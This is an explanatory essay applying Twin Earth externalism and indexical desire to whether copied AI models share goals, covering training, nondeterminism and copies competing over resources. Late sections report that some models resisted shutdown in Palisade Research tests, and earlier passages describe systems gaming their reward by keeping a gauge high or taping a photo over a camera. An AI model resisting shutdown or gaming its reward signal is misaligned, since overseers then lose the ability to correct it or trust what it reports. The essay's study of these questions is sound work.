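# Whether identical copies of a trained AI in different environments share the same goals

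## Twin Earth, desires and trained models

The trained part of an AI system is a file of numbers, so an operator can copy it exactly and run the copies in different places. Comparing the files may not be enough to tell whether the copies have the same goal. Since the 1970s, philosophers of mind have debated a very similar question about people, namely whether two people who are alike in every internal respect must also believe and want the same things. Many have concluded that they need not, because what a thought is about can depend partly on the thinker's surroundings. The debate began with a story about words, which the American philosopher Hilary Putnam told in 1973 and expanded in a longer essay, "The Meaning of 'Meaning'", in 1975.

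### Putnam's two planets

In *Meaning and Reference*, Putnam (1973) used an imaginary planet to argue that no concept of meaning can satisfy both of two assumptions. The first is that knowing what a word means is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state. The second is that a word's meaning fixes its extension, the set of things the word applies to.

Twin Earth is like Earth in almost every detail, and its inhabitants speak what they call English. The liquid in Earth's rivers, rain and taps is H2O, but on Twin Earth it is a liquid with a long and complicated formula, which Putnam shortens to XYZ. Nobody can tell the two apart at normal temperatures and pressures, and each population calls its own liquid "water". Visitors from Earth would at first suppose that the word means the same in both places, but after doing some chemistry they would report home that on Twin Earth "water"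 means XYZ.

Putnam then moves the thought experiment back to 1750, when nobody on either planet knows the chemistry of the liquid they call "water". Oscar lives on Earth and Twin Oscar on Twin Earth, and they have the same appearance, feelings and inner monologue. Putnam estimates that scientists would need about fifty more years to discover that the two liquids differ. Still, Oscar's word "water" applies to H2O in 1750, just as it does on Earth today, and Twin Oscar's applies to XYZ. Their psychological states match but the extensions of their words differ, so psychological state alone cannot fix extension.

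Putnam holds that "water" already applied only to H2O in 1750, though a sceptic could say that it applied to any clear drinkable liquid until chemistry narrowed it. Putnam defends his view by describing how people explain such words. Someone points at a glass, says "this is water", and means by it whatever is the same liquid as this. What counts as the same liquid is a matter for investigation, and a whole population can get it wrong for centuries. An Earthling of 1750 who called a glass of XYZ "water" would therefore have been mistaken. This argument depends on the fact that the liquid in Earth's lakes happens to be all of one kind. If some of it had been H2O and some XYZ, the English word would have covered both, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* explains, and the Oscars' words would have applied to the same things.

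Putnam also had more ordinary examples. He said that he could not tell an elm from a beech and had exactly the same concept of both, yet his word "elm" still applied only to elms. This led to his well-known conclusion that meanings "just ain't in the head".

### From words to desires

In 1973 Putnam described the two Oscars as having the same thoughts, even though their words applied to different liquids. Tyler Burge, another American philosopher, went further and argued that their thoughts differed too.

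Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, uses a medical case. A patient has many true beliefs about his arthritis, such as that he has had it for years and that it makes joints stiff. He also believes, falsely, that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and he accepts the correction. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body, pains and history of words heard and spoken, in a community that differs only in using "arthritis" for a wider range of rheumatoid ailments, including his thigh trouble. The word does not mean arthritis there, and it is hard to see how else he could have picked up the notion of arthritis. Burge concludes that the man in this community does not believe that he has arthritis in his thigh. He believes something else, which may well be true.

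Three years later, Burge (1982) returned to Twin Earth in *Other Bodies* and drew the conclusion about attitudes that Putnam had not drawn. Adam, on Earth, and his counterpart on Twin Earth both think the words "There is some water within twenty miles, I hope". Adam hopes for water, but his counterpart has never come across water and hopes for the local liquid, which Burge calls "twater".

Burge argues that the twins differ in what they think as well as in what their thoughts are applied to. He contrasts their case with one in which Alfred believes of the apple in front of him that it is wholesome, and someone replaces it with a lookalike that is rotten inside. Alfred's belief now concerns a different apple and is false, but it is natural to say that he thinks the same thing as before and has applied it to another object. If the water case worked like that, the twins would share a single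 hope directed at two liquids. Burge denies this because, in a report of what Adam hopes, the word "water" shows how Adam thinks of the liquid. Replacing it with "H2O" or "the liquid that covers two-thirds of the earth" could make the report false, since Adam might never have thought of water in those terms.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* contrasts beliefs, which are true if the world is the way the believer takes it to be, with desires, which succeed if the world comes to be the way the person wants it. The satisfaction condition of a desire or goal is what must be the case in the world for it to be met. Suppose Adam and his counterpart are in matching deserts, each ten miles from a lake of XYZ. Only the counterpart has what he hoped for, although Adam would happily drink from the lake and never find out that it wasn't what he wanted. Their hopes have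 different satisfaction conditions even though nothing inside either man registers the difference.

Narrow content depends only on a system's internal state, so exact duplicates must share it. Wide content depends partly on the environment and can differ between duplicates. *Mind and meaning* (Jackson and Rey, 1998) describes narrow content as what individuals identical "from the skin in" would share across different environments. A single desire might have both kinds of content, and philosophers dispute whether narrow content exists at all. Externalism is the view that what a state is about depends at least sometimes on things outside the system. Internalism is the view that internal state alone determines what it is about.

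Externalism is compatible with thoughts being inside people's heads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* repeats a comparison from the philosopher Donald Davidson that shows how. A red patch on the skin counts as sunburn only if the sun produced it, and an identical patch with another cause is not sunburn, but the sunburn is still on the skin.

### What a trained model is

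Putnam and Burge had to stipulate their duplicates. With trained models, people make them routinely.

A trained model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for calculating with them. In the kind of training relevant here, a program runs the model, scores its behaviour, adjusts the weights slightly to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, and repeats this many times. After training, the weights usually stay fixed. When the model runs, it receives an input called the context, such as the text so far for a language model or recent camera images and sensor readings for a robot. The intermediate numbers the computer produces during the calculation are called activations. Some systems also store memory that they can consult later. A system's internal state at a given moment consists of its weights, activations, context and any stored memory.

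Copying a model means duplicating the file that holds its weights, which takes one command and reproduces them exactly. Here, "copy" means a running system that uses the same weights as another, which is one of several ways to count AI systems. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that a user talks to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or a piece of hardware. On his view, a single file could support a very large number of these entities.

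The reward in training is a score that the trainers' program calculates and uses to change the weights. It is distinct from the goal of the trained system, if it has one. Suppose trainers reward a robot whenever a gauge shows that a tank is full. A robot that tends to keep the tank full will score well, and so will one that tends to keep the gauge reading high by any available means. The trainers will see no difference between the two as long as filling the tank is the only available means. After training, the reward can stop, and the robot will still do whatever it learned to do.

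Such a machine may not have goals if having a goal requires a mind, but the question about copies needs only a weaker sense of "goal". A thermostat set to 20 degrees switches the heating on when its reading is too low, for example after someone opens a window. In the weaker sense, its goal is a room at 20 degrees, because it acts to bring about that result across a range of disturbances, and we can state exactly what would meet the goal without supposing that the thermostat feels the cold. Chalmers similarly credits language models with "quasi-desires", a term that leaves open whether they have real desires.

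Even a thermostat's goal can be unclear. If someone holds a warm cup against the sensor, the heating goes off even though the room is cold. One can describe this as failing to keep the room warm or as succeeding in keeping the sensor warm, and the wiring is the same under both descriptions.

### A tank at two sites

Suppose a robot looks after a tank by watching the level, opening a valve on a supply pipe when the level drops, and closing the valve when the tank is full. Engineers train it at site A, where the pipe carries water. They then load the same weights into a second robot of the same make at site B, where the pipe carries a different liquid that the robot's sensors cannot distinguish from water. If the two tanks drain at the same rate and the stored memories match, the two robots are in the same internal state, but their environments differ in the kind of thing the goal is about.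 We call that kind the relevant kind, and any such pair of systems a twin case.

The robot case is in some ways cleaner than Putnam's. Human bodies are mostly water, so a Twin Oscar who has drunk XYZ all his life cannot be Oscar's exact duplicate, a flaw that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges in the best-known version of the story. A robot need not contain water. The robots also avoid a second objection, because they don't use words. *'Water' and 'Water'*, a 2025 article, objects that Putnam's argument works only if both Oscars utter the same word, and that no plausible account of what makes two utterances the same word implies that they do. The robots only need to share a machine state, and the engineers know they do because they copied it.

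In another way the case is messier than Putnam's, because Twin Oscar grew up with XYZ, while the robot at site B runs weights that were trained around water. An exact parallel would need a second robot, trained from scratch at site B, whose weights happened to come out identical. How much this history matters depends on what fixes wide content, which externalists disagree about.

So do the two robots have one goal or two?

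The two robots seem to share one goal, because they are identical inside. If someone swapped them overnight, nothing at either site would change. The goal that explains why the robot at A opens its valve at a given moment should also explain why the robot at B opens its valve at the same moment, so a second goal would add nothing to the explanation.

But two also sounds right, because different liquids would satisfy them. At A the robot has done its job when there is water in the tank. If somebody secretly connected A's pipe to B's supply, the robot would go on filling the tank and the gauge would go on reading full, and it would be quite natural to say that the robot was now failing without any sign of it. At B a tank full of that same liquid is exactly what the robot is there to maintain. If the same contents count as failure at one site and success at the other, the goals have different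 satisfaction conditions, and on Burge's reasoning that makes them different goals. (An internalist can answer that it is the site managers who want different liquids, and that their wishes are not the robots' goals.)

The pull in both directions is more than confusion. In *Water is and is not H2O*, Tobia, Newman and Knobe gave 600 people online Twin Earth stories about water, gold and tigers, and analysed the answers of the 391 who passed the comprehension checks. Some read about a liquid exactly like water on the surface but with a different chemical make-up. Of these, 25% said that the liquid is not water, the answer philosophers had taken to be obvious, and 21% said that it is water. The other 54% said that it is water in one sense but in another sense not truly water at all. When the liquid also looked different and was undrinkable, 81% said simply that it was not water, so the divided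 answer seems to arise when something resembles water on the surface but differs in composition.

These participants classified a liquid and weren't asked about goals, but the result applies fairly directly to goals. If "water" has a sense that covers anything with the right look and uses, then in that sense both tanks contain water and the same satisfaction condition applies to both robots. In the sense that depends on chemistry, only the tank at site A contains water.

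Putnam later treated a Twin Earth speaker's "water" sometimes as the same word as ours and sometimes as a word with a different meaning, depending on why he was translating it (*Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'*, Putnam 1982). Something similar seems to apply to the robots' goals. A technician tracing a sticky valve through both machines has good reason to say they share a goal, but someone about to drink from the tank at site B should not assume that the robot maintaining it has the goal of keeping it full of water.

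## Checking what is identical and what differs

The two tank robots were identical inside by assumption, but anyone with a real pair of copies has to check whether they are identical. Being told that "the same AI" runs at both sites isn't enough, because people use that phrase for several different relations.

| What the two copies have in common | What it means | Does a twin case need it? |
|---|---|---|
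| Pretraining run | Both descend from one long first stage of training, though engineers may have adjusted them differently since | No, and it is not enough |
| Parameters | Every weight has the same value in both | Yes |
| Context | Both are processing the same input, including sensor readings | Yes |
| Stored memory | Any notes or logs they can consult have the same contents | Yes |
| Activations | The intermediate numbers are the same | Yes, but they follow from the rest |
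| Training role | Trainers rewarded both for the same kind of job | Not as a separate condition |

Two copies with the same weights, context, memory and program will have the same activations if their computers do arithmetic in the same way. Training role matters when one set of weights does several jobs. For example, trainers can reward a model for arguing a case in some conversations and for judging the arguments in others, and it may then make sense to treat the debater and the judge as two agents. But only the context shows the model which job it is doing, so two copies with the same weights and context have the same role.

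*How to Count AIs* (2026) notes that anyone copying an AI agent must choose whether to copy only the weights, the weights and the standing instructions, or both plus the whole conversation so far. Only the third option could produce an identical copy of the agent.

The comparison also depends on what the goals belong to. If they belonged to the abstract model, both sites would have the same owner of goals and there would be nothing to compare. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, agree with Chalmers that a single conversation is a better place to look for a mind than the abstract model or the hardware. Hardware is a poor candidate because data centres pass one conversation between many machines, and one machine handles many conversations at once. The choice hardly matters for the tank robots, since each has its own computer running one continuous stream of input.

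### Where a copy ends

Whether two systems are duplicates depends on where one draws the boundary around each. Chalmers discusses this for people in *Twenty-First Excursus*, and much of the discussion also applies to machines. Intrinsic duplicates match physically. Functional duplicates have the same organisation, meaning that their parts can be in corresponding states and change state in corresponding ways, whatever they are made of. Oscar and Twin Oscar are only functional duplicates, because their bodies contain different liquids.

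A physical match at one moment is not always enough. Chalmers cites the philosopher Justin Fisher's example of an imagined species whose brains work properly only under pulses of cosmic rays that arrive every hundredth of a second. One of these "pulselings" and a member of a species that evolved without the pulses could have identical brains for an instant, even though one is driving down a road and the other is playing the saxophone. Chalmers therefore requires duplicates to have the same local dispositions as well, meaning the same tendencies to go from one internal state to another.

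Two computers could hold the same weights and activations while running different programs on them. A snapshot of those numbers would be identical even if only one computer was managing a tank, so the program belongs inside the system's boundary. I would also include the connections to the valve, since a signal that opens the valve at A might close it at B.

Otto's notebook raises the opposite worry, that the boundary is too tight. Otto, a character from an earlier paper by Andy Clark and Chalmers, has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what other people would remember. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of his cognitive system. On that view, someone with the same brain and a different notebook is not his duplicate. Now suppose each tank robot can consult a site manual, and B's manual names the liquid in the pipe. If the manual is outside the boundary, the robots can be twins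 until B's robot looks up the liquid, but if it is inside, they never were twins. The manual belongs inside because stored memory that a system can consult is part of its internal state. A label on the pipe that the robot cannot read stays outside.

It is best to decide what counts as part of each robot before asking about its goals. If that includes the contents of the pipe, the two robots cannot be duplicates, but we learn nothing about what they are trying to do.

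### Same weights, different states

Copies with the same weights have different activations as soon as their inputs differ. Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* describes two of the company's humanoid robots tidying a bedroom and making the bed together. Both run the same learned policy, but each has its own cameras, and they exchange no messages. They receive different images from opposite sides of the bed, so their activations differ. They are therefore not a twin case, even though they have the same weights and are making the same bed.

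Text models don't seem to discard differences in their input, even ones that don't matter to their task. Two copies may therefore stay in different states after a small difference between their environments, such as a cat crossing the yard at one site. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that in a standard language model, different prompts almost surely lead to different activations at the last position, which the model uses to predict what comes next. These activations are a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the weights, so for any two prompts, the gap between their activations is either zero for all possible weights or zero only for a vanishingly small set of weights. The first case is ruled out because one can construct weights that give the two prompts different activations. Random initial weights have zero probability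 of falling in the small set, and ordinary training doesn't move them into it.

The proof treats weights as exact numbers, but computers round them, so Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for exceptions in real models. They compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no two with the same final activations. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the proof from activations to the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words. So one stray message can change a chatbot's state for as long as the message stays in its context, although the change may be far too small to matter.

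This doesn't settle the matter for robots, because Nikolaou and colleagues leave open what happens in models that process images or music. Their theorem also applies only when inputs differ, so if the two liquids produce the same sensor readings, it gives no reason to expect the robots' states to differ.

States can also differ when the input is the same. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes an experiment in which a large language model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, on a setting that always picks the most probable next word. This produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 were the same for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words), and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The answers differed because computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers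 can change the result. For example, 0.1 plus 10^20 minus 10^20 comes to 0 if the addition is done first and 0.1 if the subtraction is. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order. When Thinking Machines fixed the order, all 1,000 answers were identical. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics processors can also affect the output.

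Two customers of a busy chatbot service can't assume that their copies are in the same state, even if they type the same words. Two robots of the same make, each running a single stream on its own computer, are more likely to match. Functional duplicates can differ in digits that never affect what they do or would do, but a rounding difference that leads one copy to output a different word is a real difference.

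How long a twin case lasts depends on how often one site receives an input that the other does not. Suppose that each hour carries an independent 1% chance of such an input, such as a bird landing on a sensor, and that any such input permanently changes the robot's state. The probability that the two robots are still in the same state after 100 hours is 0.99^100, or about 37%. It falls below one half after 69 hours and is less than 0.1% after 30 days. For a 90% chance of the twin case lasting a year, the hourly risk would have to be about 1 in 83,000.

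The assumption that the bird changes the robot's state permanently matters a lot. Suppose instead that the robot's context holds only the last ten minutes of readings and that it has no other memory. Ten minutes after the bird lands, nothing inside the robot reflects the landing, and if the tanks are still in step, the two robots are back in the same state. The chance that they are in the same state at hour 100 is then the chance that no bird landed in the last ten minutes, which is 0.99^(1/6), or about 99.8%. With a shorter memory, the chance would be even higher.

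Copies in different states can still have the same goal. If two robots both work at site A and a bird lands on one of them, their states differ, but presumably both still have the goal of a tank full of water. Differences in state do make it harder to tell why two copies have different goals. Any difference between the goals of internally identical copies must come from their surroundings or their past, but once their internal states differ, it could also come from what they have stored or are processing. Either can change what an agent pursues even while its weights stay fixed.

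### Ways for two sites to differ

Any two sites differ in many ways, most of them irrelevant to the goal. Several kinds of difference can make a twin case, and some are much harder to detect than others.

Water and its substitute at site B are different natural kinds with different compositions, so some test would tell them apart even if the robot has no equipment for it. Whether a banknote is money, however, depends on institutions. A banknote that the government withdrew yesterday is physically the same as it was last week, so no examination of the paper would reveal that it is now worthless. A machine that counts cash could be in the same internal state before and after the withdrawal.

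Environments can also differ in which particular objects they contain. Two tanks from one production line may match in every respect that a robot can measure, but they are still two tanks. If each robot's goal concerns its own tank, every ordinary deployment involves this kind of difference. Lastly, a policy for a robot arm can receive the same numbers for a cube's position from a camera viewing a cube on a table or from a simulator, where the cube is only a record in a computer's memory.

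Some goals, or parts of goals, cannot differ between copies in this way. Chalmers calls an expression "Twin-Earthable" if duplicates could use it to refer to different things without relying on what their communities mean by it. Names and words for natural kinds are Twin-Earthable, but "two", "and", "cause" and "friend" do not seem to be, at least in their core uses. If a robot's goal is to keep exactly two valves open, "exactly two" requires the same number for a copy on another planet, though the valves may be different. This is worth checking early, because if nothing in the goal could vary in this way, the Twin Earth argument gives no reason to think that the copies' goals differ.

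### Dennett's argument that a rich system will notice

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that a system with rich enough connections to the world would be very hard to fool with a substitute environment. In his view, to have beliefs and desires is just to be a system whose behaviour people can predict reliably and in detail by treating it as a rational agent. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, starts with a thermostat. He thinks it is too generous to say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold or the boiler is on, because it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. Its mechanism only gives us grounds to say it believes that something is too F or too G, and that doing K will make it more F. The same mechanism, connected to other inputs and outputs, can control the amount of water in a tank or the speed of a train.

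Dennett then improves the thermostat. He gives it an eye to pick out shivering people, an ear so that people can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also chooses and buys the boiler's fuel and checks the weather stripping. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs that the system could do without internal changes. Eventually, he says, a single interpretation of its states is "practically (but never in principle)" forced on us. If someone changes the environment of such a system, "it will notice, in effect", and its internal state will change. He thinks a person could in principle go to Twin Earth without ever noticing, but only if Twin Earth were almost an exact replica of Earth. Otherwise, the traveller's state would change dramatically on arrival.

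If the tank robot's only sensor is a float, B's liquid can be almost anything that holds the float up. If engineers add a scale, the liquid must also have the density of water for the readings at the two sites to match. A thermometer and a heater would require it to warm up at the same rate as water, and a conductivity probe would require it to conduct electricity equally well. Even then, readings that have matched for months could differ on the first cold night, when the water freezes and the other liquid doesn't. Each new instrument either gives different readings at the two sites, which ends the twin case, or requires B's liquid to be more like water than we had assumed.

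Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, applies the argument to the goals of AI systems. Suppose trainers reward a machine whenever its camera shows piles of paperclips. As with the tank and its gauge, the goal could be paperclips or only images of them, and a clever machine might tape a photograph over the lens. If the reward also depends on the feel of wire going in and the sound of clips landing on the pile, the goal more plausibly concerns actual paperclips. Petersen also notes the philosopher Fred Dretske's reply that, as long as the list of sensory routes is fixed, one can always say the system is only tracking one or another of the readings on the list. That is harder to say if the system can learn new routes. A copy with frozen weights would have difficulty learning them unless it can use its stored memory to do so.

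So exact twin cases should be rare among sophisticated systems that run for a long time, but I don't think this makes the question about goals go away. Irrelevant differences can easily change a system's internal state. If the pump at B hums at a slightly different pitch, B's robot may receive different readings and stop being an exact twin of A's, even though nothing in it reflects the fact that the liquid isn't water. We can still ask whether the two robots have the same goal, and the hum doesn't help us answer. Dennett's argument helps when the system registers the relevant difference itself, which here is the difference between water and the other liquid. A twin case also doesn't need to last. If the sensors take 100 hours to reveal the wrong liquid, we can ask what the robot was trying to keep in the tank during that time.

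Better sensors also do little about some of the other differences. An instrument pointed at a banknote cannot detect that the government has withdrawn it, although a system that reads the news might find out. As for individuals, Dennett himself says that a thermostat's belief is about a particular boiler because the thermostat is fastened to that boiler. He thinks that a person's belief that the boiler is on is likewise about the one in their cellar rather than its twin on Twin Earth, and that settling this requires facts about where the person is. So even on his account, internal organisation narrows down what a state is about but does not fully settle it.

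### One training run or two

Putnam's twins have always lived apart, but engineers installed the weights from one training run in both tank robots. The robot at site B is more like Oscar the morning after someone secretly moved him to Twin Earth. To match Putnam's story, the robots' weights would have to come from separate training runs.

Separate training runs hardly ever produce the same weights. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) took two copies of a partly trained network, altered one slightly, and trained both on the same data with the same random choices. Changing a single weight early in training was enough to lead the two networks to different solutions, but the same change made later usually was not. Two robots that train from scratch at different sites would receive slightly different readings from their first minutes, so we should not expect their final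 weights to match.

Training two models to identical weights takes effort, even with the same data. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues point out in *OPEN-1B* (2026) that following a published training recipe exactly still gives slightly different weights, because of the same rounding that produced 80 answers about Feynman. They fixed the order of the data and the arithmetic so that anyone can repeat a training step and get exactly the same numbers. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) describes pairs of complete training runs on medical images, under similar controls, whose final weights matched to the last bit.

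That suggests how to construct a proper Putnam pair, at least in imagination. Language models learn the word "water" from text, without contact with the liquid. Suppose that by 1750 the writers of Earth and Twin Earth have produced the same books, letter for letter, about two different liquids. If engineers on each planet trained a model on those books, in the same order and with the same fixed arithmetic, they would get identical weights from entirely separate histories. The robots could end up with identical weights in this way only if every sensor reading in training also happened to match.

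## Setting apart goals that refer to the copy itself

Two copies can have conflicting goals even when both their sites use ordinary water. Suppose the tanks at sites A and B draw on one reservoir, and each robot's goal is "keep my tank full". Each robot's goal is met by a full tank at its own site, so if the reservoir runs too low to fill both tanks, only one robot can succeed. This can happen even if the sites have the same chemistry and institutions, because "my" refers to a different robot in each copy's goal.

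"Keep my tank full" is a self-referring goal, meaning that the conditions for achieving it refer to the copy that has it. Philosophers call such goals indexical, after their term for words like "I", "here" and "now", which refer to different things depending on who says them, where and when.

Suppose each tank holds 80 litres, both are empty, and the reservoir has 100 litres left. In the table, the score for "keep my tank full" is how full the copy's own tank gets, and the score for "keep every tank full" is how full the emptier tank gets.

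| Litres to A / litres to B | Copy at A, "keep my tank full" | Copy at B, "keep my tank full" | Either copy, "keep every tank full" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 / 20 | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| 50 / 50 | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 20 / 80 | 25% | 100% | 25% |

With "keep my tank full", the copies rank the three divisions in opposite orders. With "keep every tank full", the copies get the same score as each other in every row, so they have nothing to compete over. Scoring that goal by the total water in the tanks would make every row 62.5%, but the copies would still agree.

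The conflict may never show in the robots' behaviour. Two robots in the same state open their valves at the same moment and by the same amount, so if their pipes are equally wide, each tank ends up with 50 litres. Someone reading the gauges might think the robots were sharing. If B's pipe then silted up, A's robot could take its 80 litres and meet its own goal, however little water reached B.

Language models can receive instructions that differ in roughly this way. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had four running copies of one model play a game. In each of 20 rounds, every copy received 10 points and chose how many to contribute to a common pot. The program multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it evenly, so each point contributed returned 1.6 points to the group but only 0.4 to the contributor. All four copies had the same prompt. In some games, Long and Teplica instructed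 them to prioritise mutual benefit, which did not set them against each other. In others, they instructed the copies to maximise their individual points, which did set them against each other even though the wording was identical for all four.

Long and Teplica also told some groups, truthfully, that they were playing against the same model. If that changed the copies' goal from "my points" to "our points", the selfish copies should have contributed more. Copies of Qwen3 contributed up to 2.5 points more per round, but copies of Llama 4 contributed less, and copies of Sonnet 4 showed no significant change. This is a toy game, and only 7 of the 12 comparisons in this experiment reached statistical significance, but the results give no sign that knowing about one's copies reliably turns a selfish goal into a shared one.

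### Perry's shopper and Lewis's gods

The philosopher John Perry, in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), recalls following a trail of sugar round and round a supermarket counter, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell them about the mess. The trail kept getting thicker, and eventually he realised that the sack was in his own cart.

Sider points out in *Perry on the Essential Indexical* that Perry's beliefs must have changed at that moment, because he stopped following the trail. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, and he was that shopper. He gained a belief he would express as "I am making a mess". Replacing "I" with his name wouldn't capture this belief, because the thought "John Perry is making a mess" would lead him to check his cart only if he also thought "I am John Perry". Cohen (2008) explains in *Perry* that Perry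 calls beliefs about who one is, where one is and what time it is "locating beliefs", and holds that they cannot be expressed without indexicals.

Perry solves this by separating the state a believer is in from what has to be true for the belief to be correct. Everyone who would say "I am making a mess" is in the same kind of state, which explains why they all look into their carts. But each is right only if that person is making a mess. Perry also imagines a madman, Heimson, who is convinced he is the philosopher David Hume. Hume and Heimson can both think "I am Hume", but only Hume is right.

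In the same year another American philosopher, David Lewis, extended the idea to desires in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*. Lewis imagined two gods who know every fact about their world, including that one god lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna while the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. A complete description of the world can therefore fail to tell someone who they are in it, and Lewis proposed that what people believe or want is a property they take themselves to have or want to have. A robot with a full plan of both sites in memory, including the level in each tank, could be in the gods' position if it didn't know which robot on the plan it was.

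On Lewis's account, both tank robots want the same property, having a full tank. But different facts would give each robot that property, so their goals have different satisfaction conditions. It is therefore correct to describe the goals either as the same or as different. (Some philosophers generalise the first description into a rule that determines a goal's satisfaction condition from the copy's situation.) As with the two liquids, the more useful description depends on the purpose. Someone allocating the last 100 litres has to treat the goals as different.

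Philosophers disagree about whether acting in the world requires "I" thoughts. In *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990), the American philosopher Ruth Millikan denies that an agent must generally keep track, while acting, of the relation between an indexical and the thing it refers to. Perry replies in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022) that some indexicals are essential, at least in the sense he originally had in mind. The tank robot fits Millikan's view quite well. Its signals open the valve at A because somebody ran a cable there, and it needs no inner symbol for itself. So a goal can be about a copy's own tank even if the weights contain nothing like the word "my".

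### Counting agents by their goals

Self-referring goals also matter to lawyers who want to deter AI agents directly, as well as the people who use them. *How to Count AIs*, by Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, calls a goal indexical if the agent counts it as achieved only when the agent itself achieves it. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend gets to the top. A model trained to be helpful might similarly want to be the one who helps the user, not just want the user to get help. This self-reference is stricter than in "keep my tank full", since a technician could fill the robot's tank for it. If the robot's goal were to be the one that fills the tank, a technician who filled it first would prevent the robot from achieving that goal.

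Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue that copies with indexical goals would be entirely separate agents, because one copy's success or failure would not matter to another. They show why this matters for the law with the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin behaves badly, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna does nothing to deter Betty, so for the purposes of deterrence they are two agents. Now suppose each twin is happy as long as either of them gets what she wants. Anna will gladly confess to what Betty did, or give Betty her money before a court can take it. The law must then punish both to deter either, which makes them one agent for the purposes of deterrence.

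Suppose A's robot takes more than its share of water and the water authority cuts B's allowance by mistake. The penalty gives A's robot a reason to stop if both robots care about every tank, but not if each cares only about its own. The weights are identical in both cases, so the authority cannot determine how many agents it is dealing with by comparing them. It cannot do so by counting running copies either, because several copies that share a goal may work as one agent.

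According to *How to Count AIs*, whether preserving models' weights makes them less likely to resist shutdown depends on what their goals refer to. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its models, partly because some models act to avoid being shut down. But a copy whose goal concerns only itself has no reason to accept shutdown just because its weights are archived.

There is a little evidence on whether models care about their copies. The article cites tests by Palisade Research in which models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told that the computer hosted "the only copy of you" and that they would never run again. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib take this to suggest that at least some models extend their self-interest to copies. But the models were told both things at once, and a model with no interest in other copies might also resist more on learning that it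 would never run again.

Their own proposal is meant to remove the need for courts to do the counting. AI agents would run registered "algorithmic corporations" that hold property and can be sued, and the agents in charge would have an incentive to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. This leaves the problem to the agents. A manager that launches a copy of itself would have to work out whether the copy wants the corporation to prosper or wants the copy itself to prosper.

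### What "my" refers to

What would satisfy "keep my tank full" depends on whether the goal belongs to the weights or to each running copy. If it belongs to the weights, there is one owner with two tanks, and the goal amounts to "keep every tank full". If it belongs to each running copy, there are two owners competing for water. The second reading is much more natural for the robots.

Language models are a harder case. If each conversation has its own entity, as Chalmers holds, two conversations with the same model involve two possible owners of goals. Beckmann and Butlin explain that he rejects the abstract model as the owner partly because it behaves so differently from one conversation to another that no coherent set of desires fits it. When the service switches to a different model partway through a conversation, Chalmers counts a single entity throughout, while Beckmann and Butlin think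 one mind has probably replaced another.

In one experiment, Claude had to write a line to rhyme with "grab it", and researchers found that a representation of the word "rabbit" was already active before the line began. If another model took over after the line's first words, "His hunger", it would receive the text but not the activations that carried the plan to end on "rabbit", and it might well finish the line with "habit". A goal that the text doesn't mention could be lost in the same way.

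Goals might also belong to the character a model is playing. Beckmann and Butlin describe work by Gilg and colleagues, who found a pattern in a model's activations that tracks how much it favours a task. When the model is playing its usual helpful character, the pattern is strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email. When it takes on an "evil" character, the pattern becomes strong for phishing. Beckmann and Butlin therefore take seriously the idea that minds correspond to characters. On one version, each stretch of conversation in a given character has its own mind. On another, a character is a single mind that appears in many conversations, so the word "my" in a goal could refer to something two copies share.

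Exact duplicates still play the same character, because the character depends on the internal state, which is identical in both. The points above only affect whether we count the duplicates as one owner or two.

Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, doubts that we have to choose a single referent for a chatbot's "I". If a chatbot says that it is still learning and that the conversation will help it improve, "I" has to refer to something that outlasts the conversation, because any learning would happen in later training. If it says that it was speaking figuratively a moment ago when it called itself happy, "I" refers to something within the conversation. So a chatbot's "my" may also have to be interpreted case by case.

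### Training models to identify with different things

A model's behaviour may also depend on what it takes itself to be. *The Artificial Self* (2026), by Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues, describes identities a model could adopt, including its weights, a single running instance, a character and a collective. It argues that changing the model's identity can change its behaviour as much as changing its goals. Douglas and colleagues set the identity with prompts, while Hao and Ho (2026) used further training in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*.

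Hao and Ho took five models with public weights and trained five variants of each, each on a different answer to the question of what "I" refers to. The training data for each variant consisted of 1,200 short question-and-answer dialogues that stated what the model is and when it would cease to exist, but expressed no wishes, intentions or value judgements. Hao and Ho compared the 25 variants with the five original models.

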